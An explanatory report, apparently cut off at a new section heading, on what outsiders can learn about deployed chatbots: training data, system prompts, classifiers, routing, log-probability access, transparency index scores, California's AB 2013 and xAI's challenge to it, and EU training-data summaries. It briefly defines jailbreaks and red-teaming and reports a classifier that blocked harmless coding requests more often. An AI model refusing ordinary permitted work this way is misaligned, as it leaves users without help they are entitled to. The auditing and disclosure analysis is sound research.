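# What outsiders know about deployed chatbots: training data, internal workings and safety guardrails

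## What makes up a deployed chatbot, and which parts can outsiders see?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Each runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers a company sets during training.

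The developer is the company that trains the model. Outsiders are everyone without the developer's internal access, including users, researchers, journalists, courts and regulators. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's app or its API, the interface that lets programs send text to a model and receive its replies. Other developers release open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but the developer may still keep the training data secret.

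Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer copied their work, and people who have posted online or typed something private into a chat window have a similar question about their personal data. Much of that dispute is about memorization, the storage of specific training text in a model's weights. Getting a model to reproduce such text is called extraction, and testing whether a given text was in the training data is called membership inference. Researchers want to know whether the questions of a test were in the training data, because a high score may then show only recall. They also need the model to stay the same, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A regulator who assesses a model once and assumes that the company will keep serving it has the same need. Outsiders also want to know whether a chatbot's guardrails, the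 measures meant to stop it from giving prohibited output, actually work.

Developers keep details private because a rival could use information about the data or the training method, and a copyright claimant could use a list of sources in court. They also cite security, which is probably the hardest argument to dismiss. Anthropic reported one such risk in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card describes a model's tests and safeguards at release). The company judged that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. This risk is a stronger reason to guard the weights than to keep auditors out. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code.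 Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

### How a developer makes the model

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to the model. At each point the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of information about language and the world, but they contain no list of the training documents. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore can't look up what the developer trained it on.

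OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that the AI Act requires, reports that the company used more than ten trillion tokens of text and over a billion images. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. The company also used material from partners, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' settings and opt-outs), and synthetic data from its earlier models.

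After pretraining, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The developer trains it to do so in post-training, using example conversations and feedback. For instance, people may choose the better of two replies, and software then adjusts the weights to favor similar replies. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data platforms to choose between replies, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. The model also learns to refuse certain requests during post-training, which makes this stage the first layer of guardrails.

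Developers save snapshots of the weights during training, and the snapshot testers examine isn't always the one the public gets. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its chemical and biological red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a system fail, so that its weaknesses can be measured and fixed) on an earlier version without the safeguards against harmful requests. It did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected the risky capabilities to be broadly similar.

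### One message, from the keyboard to the reply

The weights are only one part of what the public uses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with extra safeguards and Mythos to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. It kept this arrangement for their successors in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

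Suppose a programmer selects Fable 5 in the Claude app, pastes in some code and asks whether an attacker could break in through it. The app adds the question to the earlier conversation and puts a system prompt in front. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator, the company running the app, and the user usually doesn't see it. It can change the model's behaviour considerably without retraining. When Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, it largely dealt with the problem by rewriting claude.ai's system prompt. API customers write their own system prompts, so they presumably got the model without that fix. Changes to a system prompt can also go wrong. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.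 Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The next part is the classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development. If the cybersecurity classifier flags the programmer's question, the app passes it to another model (Claude Opus 4.8, at launch) and tells the programmer which one. If the same question came through Anthropic's main API, it would be blocked by default, and the customer would receive a category for the refusal. Neither the app user nor the API customer learns how close the question came to getting through.

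A chatbot's refusal may come from the weights, the system prompt or a classifier, and these refusals can look the same to a user. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only send queries cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. This matters for the study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to give output its guardrails should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most prohibited requests in a category. Testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of prohibited requests for which a jailbreak works under stated rules. This rate describes the whole system they tested, not just the model. It may also differ between users, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more for people flagged as potentially high risk.

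Routing, the choice of which model answers, can also happen for reasons unrelated to safety. In ChatGPT, one menu entry covers several models. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a paying user who picked GPT-6 got GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" setting. Subscribers on the $200 plan who used up their weekly Pro allowance were moved automatically to GPT-5.6. In the API, the name "gpt-5.6" is likewise an alias for the model gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's programming guide *Using GPT-5.6*.

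The model that receives the message then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, software raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the powers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which gives probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities, are about −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. An output classifier may check the text before or while the user reads it.

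All of this can change from one week to the next. The first version of the Fable 5 system card described a safeguard that made the model less effective at frontier AI development. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users would not be notified of it. On 11 June, two days after the card's date, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model and recorded the change in the card's changelog. Later, when it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced both changes. After a silent update, which the company does not announce, a user who notices a difference has little information to explain it.

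What each person can see of these parts varies a good deal:

| Part | User of the app | API customer | Someone running downloaded weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Published descriptions | Published descriptions | Published descriptions | Yes |
| System prompt | Usually not | Their own, but not any text the developer adds | Yes, they write it | Yes |
| Classifiers | A refusal or a notice | A refusal, sometimes with a reason | Yes, they install any that run | Yes |
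| Routing | A menu label, sometimes a notice | The name they requested, sometimes a record of a switch | Yes, they choose the model | Yes |
| Computation of the reply | No | Some log probabilities at most | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | If announced | If announced | Yes, they make any changes | Yes |

The fourth column applies only to people who run the model on machines they control. Many customers use open-weight models through a hosting company, and they see no more of that company's set-up than they would of OpenAI's.

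### Black-box access, white-box access and the case between

Black-box access lets someone send inputs and read outputs but do nothing else, and every user of a chatbot has it. White-box access lets someone inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Casper and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. An auditor can use fine-tuning to look for harmful abilities that post-training has hidden.

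White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for what lies beyond the model itself, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. The boundary isn't settled, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. It also argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because this yields evidence about the very system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. These two claims are compatible, although the papers' titles and slogans suggest a sharper disagreement.

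An API that returns log probabilities along with the text falls between the two. Casper and colleagues call this a form of "grey-box" access. The text shows an outsider only the token chosen at each step, while log probabilities also show other likely tokens and how probable each was. These probabilities can differ from one day to another even when the text is identical, and researchers have used them to work out parts of a closed model's design.

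This middle level has been shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the log probabilities that closed APIs return. OpenAI gave up to 20 per token for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none for GPT-5, and at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in only some configurations. Google provided 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic has never returned them for Claude. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint (a particular model at a particular provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

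### Stated, inferred and verified

A claim about a chatbot may be based on what its developer says, what outsiders infer from its behaviour, or an independent check.

OpenAI states that it used a US government list of notorious markets for piracy when deciding which websites to leave out of GPT-6 Astra's training data. This may well be true, but the company describes the most relevant sites it crawled only by type, such as "legal and government resources", so readers have no list of sites to check the statement against.

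Outsiders can test a model's behaviour carefully and still not get a definite answer. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, each time requesting one token with its log probabilities. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared averages over neighbouring 24-sample windows and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

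There is good reason to trust the method, because the team first tested it on five open-weight models that they had altered themselves, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On the commercial endpoints, they had no independent record of changes to check the results against. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The test can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was a new model or new hardware.

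Independent verification requires someone outside the company to test the claim. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research and development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, also tested the model, and its conclusions were consistent with that judgement. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but METR's agreement is reported in Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations in that card.

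## How much do companies disclose?

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of the few regular measures of what AI developers disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots.) The index scores each company out of 100 on what it has made public about itself and its most important model. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in May 2024. The average then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

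### How the scoring works

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, including its training data and the computing power used. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. Each indicator has written criteria and an invented example of a passing answer.

In spring 2025, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. The team itself wrote reports for six other companies it chose: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined and got no score. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another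 said its team was too busy.

For the six reports they wrote themselves, the researchers searched the companies' websites, technical papers and filings with regulators, and left out news coverage. They also ran an AI agent, built on Claude 4, over the same sources. On average, the agent missed information that people had found for 8 indicators per company, and found additional information for 13. The researchers checked its findings and set all the scores themselves.

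Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first response. Many companies argued their case in emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

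### One indicator, two answers

The first indicator covers how a company acquires its training data. The criteria list seven possibilities: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create or label it, generating it with models, and anything else. To pass, the company must make clear which it uses. Other indicators cover the names of the sources and the amount of data.

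To explain how it obtained the training data for its model o3, OpenAI quoted a sentence from the model's system card. The company said it had used "diverse datasets", including information publicly available on the internet, information accessed through partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave this answer no point because the exact methods were unclear. For instance, the publicly available text could have come from OpenAI's own crawling or from a ready-made dataset. IBM received the point for its Granite models after answering that it used public datasets, crawling, licensing and synthetic data.

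The scorers were fairly strict with OpenAI here, since its sentence points to several of the seven methods. The scores on the follow-up indicators are harder to dispute. IBM named four suppliers of licensed data (OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale), while OpenAI named none. OpenAI earned only one point on the twelve data acquisition indicators, for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

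IBM got all twelve points, but Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that five of them were for things IBM does not do. IBM stated that it does not train on customers' prompts and had acquired no new data from human workers, so it also got the points for notifying users, for instructions to workers and for workers' pay. Outsiders learn something from these answers, but the test is easier for a company that collects data in a simpler way.

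### What the companies disclosed

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The lowest scorers were Mistral with 18, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. (Midjourney's model makes images, so it isn't a chatbot.) Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on AI safety. All five scored in the middle: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

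The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies passed in the subjects closest to training data, internal workings and guardrails. The last column is the average for all 13.

| Subject | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | DeepSeek | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 17% | 0% | 31% |
| Data properties | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
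| Model information | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Model mitigations | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Model behaviour policy | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Downstream mitigations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 75% |

Companies disclosed least about data properties. The five indicators in this group cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to reassemble it. Eight of the 13 companies passed none of these indicators.

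No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to show what its model can do. To pass, a company has to report the overlap for every such test and explain how it measured it. An invented example of a passing answer includes an overlap of 1.6% for a coding test called HumanEval. A company that reported the overlap for only some of its tests would fail, so failing doesn't always mean that a company disclosed nothing. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results, but none properly explained how much of its model's scores might come from recalling training data.

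Model information covers the model's size and architecture, any models it derives from, and the computing power it needs to answer. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI passed none of these indicators. OpenAI published the types of input and output that o3 handles but not its size or architecture, and the indicator for basic properties requires all of them.

The companies disclosed more about guardrails, at least in general terms. Eight listed their "model mitigations", which are mostly measures taken in post-training to reduce risks, and five of the eight matched these to particular risks. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence of how well the measures worked, but no company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. OpenAI got its point for effectiveness by comparing versions of its models with and without refusals, although the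 scorers noted that it had not tested two of its measures separately.

The average score was highest for "downstream mitigations", the safeguards around the model and the advice for businesses that build on it. Some of these points have little to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI got one for enterprise features such as encryption and audit logs, and another for labelling images from its DALL·E 3 tool with information about their origin. In a different group of indicators, it got a point for a programme that pays people who report security flaws, even though the programme excludes jailbreaks. A company can therefore score well on these indicators with weak guardrails, as long as it describes them.

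The index covers system prompts with one indicator, in its group on model behaviour policy. A company passes by publishing the full text of its default system prompt for at least one product or service and explaining where it applies. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM passed every indicator in that group, so they must have done this. OpenAI passed the other three but did not disclose a system prompt.

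The companies gave various reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google was more specific, arguing for instance that details of the training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material in it. These concerns may be real, but they don't explain the differences between companies very well. IBM passed all 34 indicators on how it made its model. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have more reason than ordinary users to ask about its data. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored 39. IBM may also have less to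 lose, since it puts the whole cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million and isn't competing to build the most capable model.

### Why open weights do not mean open data

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each passed 75% of the indicators on model information, probably because people who run open-weight models need to know their architecture. Open weights come without a list of the training documents, and the three companies passed only one of the five indicators on data properties, by stating how much data they had used.

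The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight with closed ones. This difference comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average for the closed developers, and Writer came second overall without releasing its weights. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), four of the researchers behind the index warn against assuming that a company with open weights will be open about other things. (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

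Even IBM's training data is only partly open. The company names its datasets and links to those that anyone can download, but it doesn't distribute the full collection, in order to respect the licences. Some datasets that IBM put together itself are not public. IBM still passed the indicator on replicating the data, because the criteria require a list of public and third-party data but don't require any information about data the developer made internally.

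### How far to trust the scores

The 2024 score of 58 and the 2025 score of 40 are not directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed exactly the same. The team adapted 36 from the old list and wrote 55 new ones, and it made several stricter. In 2024, a company could get a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in post-training. Other changes made points easier to get. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, and it can sometimes get a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information.

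The group of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged about 22. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points. Of these, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while OpenAI fell by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in method contributed to the 18-point fall, but they point out that seven of the nine companies lost points, and they give cases where a company stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. The criteria for data size had barely changed, judging by the earlier wording in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), so this is a real loss of information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Other cases are less clear. Meta stopped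 giving the number of chips it had used but gave their type and total running time. Mistral lost a point because its flagship was now a closed model. The examples are good evidence that some companies became more secretive, but they don't show how much of the fall this accounts for.

A company's score also depends on how much work it puts into the process. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company writing its own report can publish information that no researcher could have found, and the companies that declined may be more secretive anyway. To test the second explanation, they looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use. Companies with their own reports passed 4.6 of these on average, and the others 3.5, which suggests that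 effort explains only part of the gap. Anthropic didn't write a report, though it responded at length to the draft, and it still outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024.

The scorers judged whether an answer met the criteria, not whether it was true, which is the most serious limit for anyone who wants to know what is in a chatbot. IBM, for example, got its points for stating that it removes web addresses known for pirated material, though no one on the team examined the data. The researchers relied on companies' own statements because they thought other accounts could bias the results and might lack official confirmation. That is reasonable for an index of disclosure, but the answers remain the companies' own claims. A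 high score doesn't certify good conduct either, since a company can pass the indicator on legal protection for outside researchers by stating that it offers none.

IBM did report one outside check, in which it gave the auditing firm Schellman access to its training data for ISO 42001 certification. The index describes IBM as the only company to give outsiders such access, but the public still can't see what Schellman saw. The index also discloses that its authors' institutes at Stanford have partnerships with Google and IBM, and says these did not affect the scoring. Because the reports are public, readers can at least compare IBM's answers with the criteria.

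The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Its date can be confusing because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) also published the paper in a journal the following year. Some websites present the old scores as new. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), for example, reports a fall from 58 "last year" to 40 in 2026. The scores cover the flagship models that companies chose as of May 2025, such as o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced.

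Wan and colleagues expect scores for training data to rise in the next edition because the AI Act now requires summaries of that data, but the summaries can be vague. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI described the private datasets it obtained from third parties only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

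## What do laws and lawsuits reveal about training data?

Taking part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, but the law requires companies to disclose some information about their training data. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule, which also requires only a summary. Most of what the public knows about particular collections of books in the training data came out because authors sued.

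### Who has to publish in California

AB 2013 applies to more than the companies that train chatbots from scratch. The law, as given in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) that a business that fine-tunes someone else's model may need to publish its own summary. The law also covers free services and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

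The developer must publish the summary before each release and before any update that materially changes the system's functions or performance. The law also applies retroactively to systems released since January 2022. Its definition of training includes testing, so under the law's wording a summary should also cover the data a company uses to test its model.

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the statute, which exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use.

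According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would let Californians make informed decisions about the AI they buy and use. Its supporters included Oakland Privacy and the Concept Art Association. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement. California's Justice Department has asked to use that law's fund to pay for checking whether developers comply and for acting against those that don't. The state could therefore sue a developer that publishes nothing, or too little. But the statute only requires a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so it's hard to know what would count as too little.

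### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. The table lists the summary's answers next to the twelve topics in the law.

| What the law requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers; no names |
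| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, in ranges if need be | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some may be under copyright; some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Some data comes through partners; no terms |
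| Whether they include personal information | Some data may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers) | Some data may |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
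| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses nearly every topic, but very little of what it says would help anyone check its data. For example, the law requires the company to say whether the datasets contain personal information, and OpenAI says only that they "may include" it. The date of first use is also odd, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The company may have meant only the systems that the law covers, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in the summary.

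Anthropic's summary is longer. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston says it may be the best among its peers but argues that it still breaks the law. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers too low by a factor of at least 10,000. (Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion.) Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He found no dates of first use in the summary or the card. Anthropic says its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in its sources, which would be true of any dataset.

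Johnston also ran the summary through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified the whole document as AI-generated. This may show that little effort went into the summary, but it doesn't show that the contents are wrong. The missing dates are better evidence against Anthropic, because anyone can compare the document with the statute.

xAI posted its summary on 30 December 2025, one day after it sued California to stop the law. Popular AI reports that the company also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. Smaller companies are likely to copy these examples. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, observes that many developers seem to have been waiting to see what the largest ones would publish.

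### xAI's case against the law

xAI makes three arguments in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continues. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. Developers look for good data that their rivals aren't using, according to xAI, so a description of its datasets would give those rivals a "roadmap". It adds that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data.

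California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product. Its attorney general told the appeals court that they help people choose between AI systems and called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argues that xAI has not identified any particular trade secret it would have to publish.

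Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, but he ruled that xAI had the right to sue (PPC Land, 2026). xAI had published only a limited summary, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, so the threat of enforcement was real enough to support a case.

Bernal found xAI's trade secret claims too general. The company had argued that differences between datasets matter in competition, but it had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts can usually receive such details under seal, so xAI could probably have given more of them without making them public.

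Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains why a summary of training data need not reveal much. If xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can state that it filters its data and keep the method secret. Hattingh also finds some merit in xAI's case. AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, and it applies to models that companies released before the law existed. A company can avoid future duties by leaving the California market, but it can't undo a release from 2022. The state could also have served part of the public's interest by requiring companies to report to a regulator rather than to the public.

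The argument about compelled speech turns on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
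- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case, permits factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive it.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and he chose intermediate scrutiny. He seemed inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He rejected the claim that consumers could make no use of the information. But he thought it too early to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to, and he gave xAI "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point in the end.

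Hattingh lists several uses for the information. Dates can show where a chatbot's knowledge is out of date, and sources can help people spot biases or judge whether a model saw test questions in training. These are good reasons for a law like AB 2013, but the summaries companies have posted are too vague for most of these uses. If summaries like OpenAI's satisfy the law, it poses very little risk to xAI's trade secrets but also brings California very little benefit. Requiring more detail would increase both the benefit and the risk.

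xAI argued that the statute is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal was unpersuaded, since xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. xAI has a stronger argument about the amount of detail required. The list of twelve topics is also open-ended. When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

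The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. It is considering only whether to suspend enforcement temporarily. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and developers still have to publish. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling could also endanger other disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish information about how they handle serious risks. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting California, in which it urges the court to apply a relaxed test to accurate information about products.

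### The European form

The AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for each general-purpose model, written on a template from the European Commission. The company ticks a size range for each kind of data, then describes the public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else it used. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Because every company fills in the same template, readers can at least see which sections a company has answered poorly.

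OpenAI has published forms for at least three models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after that model's release. The Commission gained the power to fine companies and inspect models on 2 August. The form for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September, one day before the model's release in the EU.

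The GPT-6 Astra form contains several facts missing from the California summary. OpenAI used more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts or captions. The latest data is from August 2026. Part of the synthetic data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models, including some from third parties that OpenAI does not name.

The form also says that OpenAI's crawled data dates from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the California summary says the company began collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had saved, though neither document says so.

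Other answers are much less useful. The top range for text has no upper limit, so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 100 trillion. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives. For private data from third parties, it reused the vague wording from its GPT-5.2 form.

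The largest gap between what the Commission asked for and what OpenAI disclosed concerns websites. In its July 2025 template, the Commission told large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they had crawled, measured by amount of content, but OpenAI gave only types of site. A list of domains would have let website owners look for their own.

### Looking for one book

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a book she published in 2015. She can learn from the California summary that some of the data may be under copyright, but not whether it includes her book.

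The European form gives her a little more information. It names Common Crawl, whose public index she can search for her own website or for a page with a pirated copy of the novel. A match would show that the page was in the archive, but not that OpenAI kept it, because the company filtered the data before training and has not published what it removed. If she runs her own website, its server logs may show visits from GPTBot, but her novel probably isn't there. She can also ask her publisher whether it has a deal with OpenAI, since the form does not name the partners.

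She could ask OpenAI whether it used her book, but AB 2013 does not require the company to tell her. California lawmakers have considered requiring this. The February 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) proposed letting copyright owners sue a developer that did not give them a list of the materials it had used. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged state lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the data.

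If she asked about Anthropic instead, she might get a better answer, because a group of authors took that company to court.

### What the lawsuits brought out

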